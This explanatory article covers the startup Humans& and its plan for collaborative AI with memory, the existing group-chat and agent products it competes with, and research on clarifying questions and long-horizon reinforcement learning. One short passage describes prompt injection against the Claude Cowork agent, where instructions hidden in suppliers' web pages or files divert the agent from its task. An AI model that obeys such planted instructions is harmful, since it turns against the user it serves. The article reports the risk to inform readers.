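# Humans&amp; and its plan for collaborative AI software with memory

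## Chatbots, agents and group chat before the announcement

In January 2026, the AI company Humans& announced a plan to build software for groups of people who work together. Most AI products at that time served one person, who typed a request and got an answer, but the exceptions had multiplied during the autumn of 2025. By mid-January people could already add a chatbot to a group conversation, leave a program to work through a folder of files, or schedule one to run every Friday. The plan therefore has to be judged against those products as well as one-to-one chatbots.

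### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Given some text, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Software then writes a sentence by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with a chat interface.

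The context window is the amount of text a model can process when producing a reply. In a chat, the software fills that window with the conversation so far, plus any files or search results. Anything outside the window has no effect on the reply unless the software adds it back. Several products therefore have a memory feature, which saves information from one conversation for use in later ones.

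After this first stage of training, a model can continue text but does not behave much like an assistant. Post-training, which is further training that shapes the model's behavior, turns it into one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, and less from making models bigger.

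Reinforcement learning is a post-training method in which a model tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. The result depends heavily on who writes the scoring rules and what those rules reward. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes a trial service in which business customers could write their own "graders" and train a model to use the right software tool at the right moment. For example, a firm might award a point each time the model looked up a price in the correct database, and after enough rounds the model would do so more often.

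An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as searching, sending email or editing files, to reach a goal. The line between agents and chatbots is blurry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to work without constant input, break a broad goal into parts, change something outside the conversation and cope with loosely worded instructions. The bar was fairly low. A product met the test for complex goals if it used outside software three times on its own initiative, without step-by-step directions. The index also grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat ranked lowest, with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the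 next prompt.

Agents were not very dependable on long jobs either. According to the safety report's summary, reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), they could reliably finish some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These figures measure working time, not calendar time. A three-week job may contain only a few hours of work, with long waits while people make decisions.

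### Six people and a supplier

Suppose six people at a small manufacturer have three weeks to choose a new packaging supplier. The buyer runs the search. The head of finance wants the lowest price, and the warehouse manager needs two deliveries a week. A designer cares about print quality and goes on leave in the second week. A lawyer has to read the contract, and the managing director has to sign it.

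In week one, the six people agree on what they need and list candidates. In week two, they compare the candidates, ask for quotes and chase one another for opinions. In week three, the favourite raises its minimum order, some of them have to think again, and they decide. No step is intellectually hard, but the process is difficult because the six people know different things at different times.

### Talking it over in one chat

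For the opening discussion, the team could bring ChatGPT into the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later OpenAI began extending it worldwide to logged-in users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The list did not include the Enterprise plan, which is a drawback for a work team. A user could invite between one and twenty people by sending a link. Everyone saw the same thread and could upload files or ask for a web search.

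OpenAI had trained the model to reply or stay silent according to the flow of the conversation, and anyone could make it answer by writing "ChatGPT" in a message. A reviewer at Make Tech Easier exchanged greetings with friends without interruption but found that the chatbot sometimes jumped in uninvited, and recommended a setting that limits it to replying when mentioned. ChatGPT could therefore speak without a direct request, but only in response to messages as people wrote them. OpenAI's description doesn't mention it reopening a thread after three days of silence to ask about missing quotes.

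The group chat remained available, so the team could return to it in week three. However, ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in the chat or create new memories from it. This was a sensible privacy rule, but it also meant that the next group chat started without any context from the previous one. Shared projects partly solved this problem by giving invited collaborators a common space with a memory confined to that project. OpenAI recommended them for long-running work such as client accounts.

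Microsoft (2025) had introduced Groups in its Copilot assistant three weeks before OpenAI's pilot, for up to 32 people. Copilot could summarise threads, propose options, tally votes and split tasks, much as our buyer's helper would. The start-up Continua instead let people add its bot to a group chat they already had, by phone number or Discord user name. It was less clear that people wanted such tools. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* reported that most users so far preferred one-to-one conversations with AI, and that bots in groups struck many people as awkward or overly helpful. OpenAI presented its own feature as a beginning. In an email to TechCrunch, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches New ChatGPT Global Chat Feature*, it said ChatGPT would play "a more active role" over time. But it began winding group chats down on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats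 in ChatGPT*.

### Comparing the candidates

These tools were best at research, which they did for a single user. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 for Mac users on its $100 and $200 monthly plans, and opened it to $20 subscribers four days later. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the user picks a folder, lets Claude read and edit the files there, and sets a task. Claude plans the work, carries it out and asks before any significant action, while the user can queue more tasks or leave.

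For large jobs, Cowork starts sub-agents, which are separate runs of the model that each handle one part of the work with a fresh context, so documents about one supplier don't take up the space needed for the next. Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview* includes a sample request very close to the team's task: research four vendors' pricing, support reputation and integration options with sub-agents, then compare them.

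*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes an independent test on launch day. Willison asked Cowork to find recent drafts for a blog, check which were still unpublished and suggest the ones closest to ready. Cowork found 46 files, ran 44 searches of the site and suggested three drafts. Willison called it a good response, although one of the three had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for the blog. A similar mistake in a supplier comparison might be a discount that lapsed last year, and someone would need to know the trade to catch it.

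There was also a security risk from prompt injection, which Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to divert the model from its task. An agent that reads suppliers' own websites runs that risk. Anthropic acknowledged that its defences were incomplete and told users to take precautions. Willison thought it unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise "suspicious actions".

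For the team, the larger limitation was that the other five could not take part in the buyer's Cowork session. In January 2026, sessions stayed on one machine, users could not share them, and the memory feature did not work with Cowork. The buyer could have a good supplier comparison by lunchtime and email it to the others, but the warehouse manager could not join the session to ask why the supplier with the best delivery record came third.

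Notion, an app in which teams keep shared documents and databases, came a little closer. Its personal agent, released in September 2025, could work for up to 20 minutes at a time across hundreds of pages, according to Kothari's *Introducing Notion 3.0*. It searched Slack and email as well as Notion and put its results in the workspace, where colleagues could see them. The user could keep a page of standing instructions that served as a simple memory. But each agent worked for one person and started when that person asked.

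### Keeping up with the thread

When the designer comes back from leave at the start of week three, a few hundred unread messages are waiting. Google and Slack both had tools for this. Google (2024) had put a Gemini side panel next to the group conversations in its Chat app. Google's help page for the early-access version lists the kinds of questions it handled, such as what a given person said about a delay and what action items a colleague had. The answers appeared in the panel, and the user chose whether to insert them into the chat. That early version could lose its history when the user refreshed the browser.

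In August 2025, Google began automatically showing a summary card when a user opened a conversation with many unread messages (Google, 2025). The designer would see a summary of recent discussion in that conversation, but would still have to work out which messages needed an answer.

Salesforce (2026), which owns Slack, released a rebuilt Slackbot on 13 January 2026, at almost the same time as Cowork. It went to customers on two of Salesforce's business plans, with a rollout that ran into February. Slackbot searched the conversations and files its user had permission to see and answered questions such as "What did we decide about the Q4 budget?" It could also draft documents, find a meeting time and set reminders, so it could give some help with work over several days when prompted. Salesforce called it a personal agent and kept each user's exchanges with it private. That is reasonable for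 an office, but it has a drawback in our example. If the head of finance and the warehouse manager each ask Slackbot where things stand, each gets a separate answer and neither learns what was worrying the other. Salesforce Ben, a site that covers the company's products, also mentions a ready-made Slack agent, Slack Channel Expert, and templates for employee-facing agents. Slackbot was promised as the coordinator of all these agents but did not yet fill that role.

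### Running on a schedule

For a three-week task, the clearest option was an agent that starts on its own. On 3 December 2025 Google began releasing Workspace Studio, where a user describes a routine in plain language and Gemini builds an agent to carry it out. Google's *Now available* (2025) includes the example of a reminder every Friday to update a tracker. The buyer could set that up in a minute, and could have another agent draft a weekly project update from the team's email and documents. Many organisations would only just have had access, since Google's slower release track opened to ordinary users from 5 January. Colleagues could share these agents, but each person took a separate copy, as with a template.

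Notion had promised Custom Agents that would belong to a whole team and run on schedules or triggers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Notion had released them earlier that year, so by mid-January they had been available for two weeks at most and may not have been released yet.

Event-driven agents had been available to large companies for longer. Six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, and then run without human involvement. A supplier's revised quote, for example, could start one. Someone first had to define the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards.

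OpenAI's tools for running several agents belonged to this family. Its Agents SDK, a code library from March 2025, let programmers connect agents, and the AgentKit release of October 2025 added Agent Builder, a canvas on which they could draw the connections. The usual pattern is a handoff, in which one agent sorts an incoming request and passes it to another with narrower instructions. OpenAI's *Agents* page for developers lists a guide to this pattern. In OpenAI's illustration, a classifying agent receives a customer's message and passes it to an agent that handles returns, tries to keep the customer or gives information. The finance company Ramp told OpenAI that it had built a "buyer agent" in a few hours. Multi-agent software was therefore already on sale, including for purchasing, although Agent Builder itself was still in beta and OpenAI later withdrew it. The software coordinated programs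 along routes that a developer had drawn beforehand, and the six people were not part of that workflow.

### What the team still had to do itself

By January 2026, at least one product could do each of the following: chat with a group, retain information, or act without being prompted. No product described here could do all three, and the third week of the supplier search shows why that matters.

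The favourite supplier emails to say it has raised its minimum order. A trigger could catch the email and post the new figure to the group. But the warehouse manager agreed to this supplier in week one on the understanding that orders would be small and frequent, and the new minimum makes two deliveries a week impractical. The designer was away and never gave a view on the print samples, and the others have taken the silence for consent. Somebody has to connect the email with a remark made two weeks earlier, see whose agreement no longer holds, and decide whether to raise it with that person privately or in front of the managing director. The buyer could not have written a rule for this on day one, and in January 2026 nobody else would have done it if the buyer didn't.

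Sharon Zhou, a vice-president for AI at the chipmaker AMD, thought the cause was partly how developers trained the models. In *Chatbots That Build Community*, Zhou (2025) argued that moving AI beyond one-to-one relationships would require post-training on longer contexts and reinforcement learning in settings with several humans and several objectives. ChatGPT's uneven behaviour in group chats fits that view, since OpenAI had trained it for groups and it still got the timing of its replies wrong. But many of the team's obstacles were product decisions. OpenAI switched memory off in group chats and Salesforce kept Slackbot private, both for reasons that a user might endorse and that better training would not remove. Anyone who wanted one assistant to follow six people through three weeks of work had to teach it when to step in and decide what it could remember about each person and repeat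 to the others.

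## What Humans&amp; said in January 2026 it would build

Humans& introduced itself on 20 January 2026 as a company that would train AI for this kind of work. It posted a statement on its website and LinkedIn, and the New York Times published a report by Cade Metz the same day. TechCrunch published an interview with the founders on 22 January. Most other coverage drew on these sources and often mixed what the founders had said with reporters' interpretations.

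Five founders had started the company about three months earlier. Andi Peng had worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude at Anthropic. Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, and Yuchen He had helped build the Grok chatbot at xAI. Georges Harik was Google's seventh employee, and Noah Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford. The company had about 20 staff. It raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion, according to company figures reported in Reuters' *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation*. This was a seed round, normally a start-up's first and smallest, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*, ranked it among the largest in AI. Harik and the venture capital firm SV Angel led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture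 arm, GV. In March the law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised on the deal, put the total above $500 million. Investors who joined after January may account for the difference.

### "Connective tissue" and the messaging app

In its statement, Humans& called itself a "human-centric frontier AI lab" and described AI as "connective tissue" between people. The technical part was a short list of research areas, which Trend Hunter's *Humans& Launches Long-Horizon Multi-Agent Models* (2026) repeats: long-horizon and multi-agent reinforcement learning, memory, and user understanding. The company also sent an announcement to the press, from which Chowdhry took a slightly more concrete idea, an "orchestrator" that coordinates workflows and delegates much of the work. In AI software, an orchestrator is usually a program that assigns jobs to agents, but Humans& apparently wanted one that would coordinate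 people as well.

The comparison with an instant-messaging app came from the Times. Landymore, in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His*, quotes the phrase "AI version of an instant messaging app" and credits it to the newspaper's report. Other writers repeated the phrase within hours, and some presented it as the company's own description. A founder may have suggested it to Metz, but the remarks the Times quoted directly were much broader. Zelikman told the paper that AI could help people do more together and that "questioning and answering" would not achieve that.

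The comparison is of limited use as a description of the product, because it puts the AI in a group conversation, where people could already use ChatGPT and Copilot. Anything new would have to come from how the AI behaved there.

Humans& said its models would have memory. Felicis, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company, wrote that the models would be able to "plan and set goals like we do". Zelikman spoke of models that coordinate with people and with other AIs. The remark appeared in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk and seems to have come from an interview with Reuters.

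Learning from experience is harder to define. The phrase can refer to all reinforcement learning, which can happen entirely before release, or to an assistant getting better at working with a particular team after months in its conversations. Users would notice only the second kind. The closest thing to it in the January accounts was the idea that the software would store what people told it.

### Questions and memory

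The most concrete promise was that Humans& would train its systems to ask users for information and keep the answers. Bowden (2026) reported this, summarising the Times, in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (the headline gets the valuation wrong). SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) adds that the models would proactively ask workers for whatever a task required.

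Chatbots already ask many questions, often at the end of a reply, but the founders told TechCrunch that chatbots do this without regard to how useful the answers would be. They blamed developers for training models on how much users immediately like a reply and how often the model answers correctly. Asking a question scores poorly on both measures because it delays the answer and may annoy the user. To train a model to ask good questions, a developer therefore has to score a later result, such as whether the final decision was better.

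In the supplier search, for example, a useful question for the warehouse manager in week one would be whether fewer, larger deliveries could work. If they couldn't, the team could rule out some cheaper suppliers before spending time on quotes. Asking the lawyer about print colours would change nothing. Both questions are equally easy to write, and a model can only identify the useful one if it has information about the decision and the people making it.

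As an example, Zelikman told TechCrunch that choosing a logo usually requires somebody to get everyone into a room and draw out what each camp wants. The founders had just done this themselves and found it tedious. It is a good example because research can't settle the choice, which depends on what the people involved think, and some of them haven't worked that out. An AI that helped would have to notice when two people who ask for something "simple" mean different things, find out who cares most, and come back with a design that most of the group can live with. The founders described this problem but did not demonstrate a system that could solve it.

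He connected the questions to memory. A model has to remember things about itself and its user, He told TechCrunch, and the better its memory, the better it understands the user. The company called this "user understanding," which TechCrunch's reporter explained as knowing each person's skills, motivations and needs and balancing them for the good of the group.

That expansion covers two different abilities. Storing that the designer is on leave in week two is easy, and several products could already do something like it for one user. Working out that the designer went quiet because the print samples were poor requires guessing at a motive, and a wrong guess can do harm if the software keeps it for months and acts on it. More memory gives a model more evidence for such guesses, so He's claim is plausible, but it also gives the model more old evidence that it could misread.

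Scale Venture Partners, an investor, said the models would help users clarify what they want, propose plans, "negotiate tradeoffs" and keep track of context. Negotiating is the most ambitious of these. A model that proposes a compromise between, say, the head of finance and the warehouse manager has to give one of them less. It could take its priorities from the managing director, weigh everyone equally or lay out the disagreement. The founders had not said which of these different products they meant to build.

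### Two readings of "long-horizon"

Long-horizon reinforcement learning scores a model on the outcome of a long series of actions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a model among other AIs or people whose actions affect its own. Both terms were in use well before Humans& adopted them, and reporters interpreted them differently.

SiliconANGLE took "long-horizon" to refer to complex tasks that take a language model hours or more. It compared the plan with a recent Google design in which a component called a metacontroller generates extra software modules to guide the model's reasoning on such tasks. If this reading is right, Humans& planned to work on a problem that large labs were already working on.

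It fits badly with what Peng told the Times, though. The opening of Metz's report, reproduced in Telecomlive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, says Peng came to see Anthropic as one of many companies building technology to replace workers. Peng complained that Anthropic loved to highlight models that worked alone for eight, 24 or 50 hours. "I think of machines and humans as complementary," Peng said. A founder with that view would be unlikely to start a company to make models work alone for longer.

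Felicis's interpretation fits Peng better. Felicis argued that people in groups depend on one another over long periods and that their actions have interacting consequences, so Humans& was putting long-term reinforcement learning at the core of its models to make them reliable partners. On this view, the horizon is the length of the shared project. A model trained on an entire supplier search could learn to bring up a remark from week one when it mattered in week three.

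The same training techniques could produce software that supports a team or software that works around it, depending on what the company chooses to reward. Zelikman had built the reinforcement learning infrastructure for agents in Grok 4, according to Chowdhry, and had earlier written STaR, a paper on training a language model on reasoning it has generated itself. This is good evidence that he could run the training.

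Reports also differed on what "multi-agent" meant. SiliconANGLE described AI models that work with other neural networks on multistep tasks, which OpenAI's tools already allowed. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk described AIs that interact with one another and with people, and that receive feedback on how well the whole group does. It expected a model to learn negotiation, delegation and consensus-building this way. He's statement to TechCrunch that the training would involve more people and AIs working together supports the newsletter's reading.

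Including people makes the plan more original but also much harder to carry out. A program can practise with other programs thousands of times overnight, but six employees will not repeat a three-week supplier search to train a model. Scale Venture Partners, an investor, briefly mentioned a possible way round this in a January blog post. It wrote that Zelikman's early work on user simulators, which are models that play the part of a person during training, "directly informs" the approach at Humans&. By September, Humans& had turned this idea into its first release, Persimmon.

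### A place of its own for the model

Humans& planned to develop its model and interface together. Peng told TechCrunch that this should give each new ability a sensible place in the product. Companies usually train a general model first and then add a chat box, which suits a model that answers when somebody types. A model that can start a conversation needs other interface features, such as a way to contact one person privately and a way for that person to tell it to wait until a later day.

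The company wanted to own what TechCrunch called the collaboration layer, the place where people talk and work together, rather than supply a model for other firms' software. The reporter suggested that the product might replace programs such as Slack or Google Docs, and the founders encouraged the idea without committing to a design.

Running the whole conversation would let Humans& decide what its model sees and when it can post. A bot inside Slack gets only the access allowed by Slack's owner, which sells a competing assistant. If its users agreed, Humans& could also observe how discussions ended, which is the kind of result that long-horizon training needs.

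The drawback is that everybody has to switch. One person can try a new chatbot in an afternoon, but a messaging app is useless until colleagues join it. If the buyer and the designer switch while the lawyer stays on email, the AI misses the lawyer's objections and its picture of the group is wrong. Continua had avoided the problem by adding its bot to chats that people already had. Humans& chose the harder route of asking people to switch to a new app, and its founders said much more about what the model would do than about how a whole team would come to adopt the app.

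### What the founders left open

The company had no product to show in January and had not decided who its product would be for. The founders hinted at both business and consumer uses, and TechCrunch imagined the software serving anything from a company of 10,000 people to a family. A large employer will want administrators, records and control over who can read what. Few families want any of that, and a teenager may not welcome an assistant that remembers everything for a parent. The same model might serve both groups, but they would probably need different rules.

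Those rules matter most for memory. An assistant that asks six people for their views will collect remarks that some of them would not make in front of the others. The founders had explained why it should remember such remarks but not who could see them, correct them or have them deleted. The Times quoted Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who traced human-centred design back to the principle of "ensuring human control". That principle does not specify which human in a group has control. It might be the person who made the remark or the manager who pays for the software.

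Accounts of the launch date also differed. SiliconANGLE, citing the Times, reported that the first product would arrive early in 2026. On 6 February, Trend Hunter wrote "later this year" in an article it labelled as AI-assisted. The Times had spoken to the founders, so its date is better evidence of what they intended, but the company's first product, Boba, did not appear until October.

### Early objections

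Critics first complained that the company's LinkedIn statement was vague. SiliconSnark's *Humans&, Human-Centric AI, and the Art of Not Mentioning a $480M Seed* (2026), a satirical piece published on launch day, called the statement a "vibes-only essay" and mocked the company for leaving out the money. The criticism about money is weak, since Humans& had given reporters the figures the same day, but the criticism about vagueness is fairer. The statement described the company's values and the research fields that interested it, but not what a customer would be able to do. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* made the same point more gently, saying it was hard to tell how the company differed from existing AI until it had a product.

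Peng's account of developing the interface alongside the model is the best answer the company gave, and it explains why there was no finished design to show. But it does not explain how anyone would know whether the design had worked. Without revealing a product, the founders could have named a measure of success, such as how often a group reaches a decision that its members still support a month later.

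Landymore's complaint was about motive. AI companies rarely admit that they want to put people out of work, and this one's founders came from firms whose leaders had predicted that AI would do so. Landymore thought the humane message might be sincere or cynical and did not decide which. The plan gives some grounds for doubt. The Times, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, reported that the software would also automate "other tasks that suit machines". Coordination is also a job. Project managers and assistants spend much of their time asking people for answers and reminding them what they agreed, so a team might need fewer of them if software did this well, even if it replaced nobody else. Peng may be right that people and machines complement each other in the group as a whole, but the person who used to organise it could still be replaced.

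SiliconSnark calculated that the funding round came to roughly $24 million per employee and asked whether an AI messaging app needed half a billion dollars from the start. TechCrunch worried that the sum might prove too small, because Humans& would need a lot of money to train and expand a new model and would compete with the largest AI companies for computing power. TechCrunch's concern is more serious, because reinforcement learning needs large numbers of expensive chips, as SiliconANGLE noted, and Bowden named the cost of training as the main reason for the size of the round. The figure per employee means little if most of the money goes on computing. Humans& was also not unusually well funded for a new lab, since Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up, had raised $2 billion the year before.

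The size of the rivals was a bigger worry. TechCrunch pointed to Claude Cowork, Gemini in Google's office programs and OpenAI's tools for running several agents, and Roko's Basilisk also saw large competitors entering the market. These companies had their own models, and Google also had the office software and its users. If a model that asked better questions proved popular, they could train one too.

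TechCrunch countered that none of them seemed ready to rebuild a model around social intelligence. This was a little generous to Humans&, because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT for groups. But OpenAI later retreated from group chats, which gives the start-up some support. A large company can quickly copy a feature and then quickly drop it when most of its users prefer to talk to the chatbot alone. Humans& had nothing else to fall back on, so it had more reason to keep working on the problem.

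The same reasoning led TechCrunch to suggest that a bigger company might buy the start-up. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all competing for researchers, and a team of 20 with this record would be attractive even if the product failed. Humans& replied that it had already turned away interested parties and did not want to be acquired. Zelikman told TechCrunch that the founders expected to build a company that would last for a generation and trusted themselves to do it. They had just raised $480 million, so they could easily refuse an offer at that point, but refusing would become harder if the training went badly or the money ran low.

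## How a model can be trained for long collaboration

Zelikman complained in TechCrunch's *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI* that developers train chatbots to give replies that are correct and that users immediately like. Both goals involve judging one reply at a time. Felicis' *Creating AI-Native Human Relationships* describes current models as "caught in short-term learning loops".

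The complaint is fairly accurate about two common training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the chatbot to give replies that the second model scores highly. The people comparing replies usually don't see how the conversation turned out. Training on correct answers uses problems with a known solution, and each problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. Neither method does much to train a model to find out what a group of people wants. Humans& did not explain its method in January 2026, so published research is the best guide to how its plan could work.

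### When a request arrives in pieces

If Zelikman was right, models should do worse when a user reveals a request gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), using 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. In the split version, the last piece on the list is that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets this piece will give three hours instead of the correct five.

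Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The rewording accounted for little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it when given new facts. The two reasoning models in the test, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better.

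Laban and colleagues also tried repeating, at each turn, everything the user had said so far, but this recovered only 15–20% of the loss. The facts were already in the context window, so giving a model more memory would not have fixed the problem by itself.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested nine models with simulated users who twice added details, twice changed their minds and twice switched to a related task. GPT 5.5's score on school maths fell from 99% to 80.5%. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1's score had fallen from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems from the same collection, although the two tests are not identical.

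Results were better for programming. GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%, while DeepSeek V3.2 did not fall. There were only 50 programming problems, so GPT 5.5's six-point drop amounts to three problems. Three other models scored zero on this part, but that may reflect the test's limits more than a lack of understanding, since some agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their allowed tool calls.

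All of these users were simulated. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 after it. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the drop may not be entirely due to the conversation.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user means, and reports a method that recovers much of the loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up documents, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. This suggests that developers can fix the weakness.

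### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the six colleagues choosing a packaging supplier ask for "the best option". The model assigns a 50% probability to their meaning the cheapest supplier rather than the one that delivers most often. A right recommendation scores 1 and a wrong one scores −0.4, because somebody has to notice the mistake and undo it. Asking first subtracts 0.1 for the interruption, and we assume the reply makes their meaning clear.

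Answering at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3

Asking first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking a question is worth three times as much as answering immediately, but a grader who scores only the first reply will prefer the answer. An immediate answer scores 0.3 on average, while a question scores zero because it contains no recommendation. A model trained on these scores will learn to guess instead of ask.

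Always asking would also be a mistake. At 95% certainty, answering yields 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, which is more than asking yields. The two choices are equally good at about 93% certainty, so a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of its own uncertainty to choose well.

The model also has to pick the right question and the right person. If it asks the lawyer about print colours, it is still only 50% sure, and the 0.1 penalty for asking lowers its expected reward to 0.2. Asking all six people a useful question loses 0.6 and leaves 0.4, barely more than guessing. If one of them can settle the question, asking only that person yields 0.9. These results depend on the penalty for an interruption, which the developer has to set and which is probably higher for the managing director than for the buyer.

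*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a grader rated the worse reply higher. A user wanted a function that would split a text file into words. One model wrote the code at once and also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not asked for. Another replied with a question about what the user wanted. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and judged the result.

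### From reasoning to asking

Some of the earlier research came from the company's founders. Zelikman's STaR, published in 2022, had a language model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. Researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a problem wrong, they could give it the answer and have it reason backwards from there.

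*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), which Noah Goodman, later a founder of Humans&, co-wrote, applied the same loop to asking questions. It used three models: a questioner, a role-player with a hidden personality and set of preferences, and an "oracle" that was given both. The oracle, GPT-4, wrote an ideal answer for each of the 25,500 combinations of task and person. The questioner then held ten practice conversations for each combination, asking up to three questions in each conversation.

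The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the questioner on it. They would keep a question about diet, for example, if the reply made a suitable pasta recipe more likely. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks.

When the researchers trained the model only on good questions, it could lose the ability to answer and just keep asking. They fixed this by also training it on answers it had written after the best conversations. But the method did not penalize questions, so it could not teach a model when to stop bothering people.

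To score each possible reply in CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who had a goal. They then scored the whole conversation by adding the quality of the result to a judge's rating of the interaction and subtracting a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write. The reply's reward was its average score across the simulations. Simulating more turns generally helped but took more computing, so the researchers settled on two as a compromise.

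CollabLLM did 18.5% better on the tasks on average than the same model prompted to ask questions, but the model was small and its scores were low. Its accuracy on hard maths problems, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The more convincing evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

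The model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to, which is the mistake in the 95% example. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. It did better on ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on 53% of them, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

Simulated users cost less than real ones, but a model trained with them may not suit real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a model role-playing as a user did not clearly improve results with real people, while training against a simulator fitted to real conversations did. Humans& later worked on this problem with Persimmon.

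### Results that arrive weeks later

CollabLLM looked two turns ahead, but the supplier search takes three weeks and perhaps dozens of messages. Long-horizon reinforcement learning is meant to train models for tasks of that length.

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to add up results over time is the discounted return:

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward 60 steps away has a weight of γ⁶⁰. If γ is 0.9, the weight is about 0.002, so the reward hardly matters. If γ is 0.99, the weight is about 0.55.

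Suppose a pleasant but useless reply earns a reward of 0.05 now, while a question earns nothing now but leads to a decision worth 1 after 60 steps. With γ at 0.9, the decision's discounted value is only about 0.002, so training will favour the pleasant reply. With γ at 0.99, that value rises to about 0.55, and training will favour the question. Changing γ alone could therefore teach the same model opposite habits from the same conversations.

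How much 60 steps cover also depends on what counts as a step. They cover two or three sentences if each step is a word fragment, but may cover the whole supplier search if each step is a message. With messages as steps, a weekend when nobody writes adds no steps.

A developer can set γ to 1 so that the final result counts in full. Much training of language-model agents effectively does this, with one score at the end. It is then hard to work out which of the many earlier actions helped or hurt the result, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

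A common training method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times. It makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, adjusting every word fragment in an attempt by the same amount. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, explains why this works less well for agents. An agent's attempt runs from ten to more than a hundred turns, and if one wrong action at turn 3 spoils it, GRPO penalises the dozens of correct actions that follow equally. In the supplier search, a model that forgot the warehouse manager's condition in week one would be penalised just as much for its accurate price comparison in week two.

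Several papers from 2026 try to give credit to individual steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* re-evaluates each step once the outcome is known. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* blends a score for the whole attempt with a score for each step. It sets the mix according to how unsure the model was of its words, on the theory that uncertain moments are more likely to be real decisions. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household chores and online shopping, which are much more orderly than office work.

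Even the simpler approach of practising in a realistic setting can help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a model inside a test environment with many apps. It beat an agent based on OpenAI's much larger o1 model by nine percentage points. It learned to read the documentation, make fewer unjustified assumptions and recover from setbacks. These habits are useful for any long job, but the model was still carrying out requests for one user.

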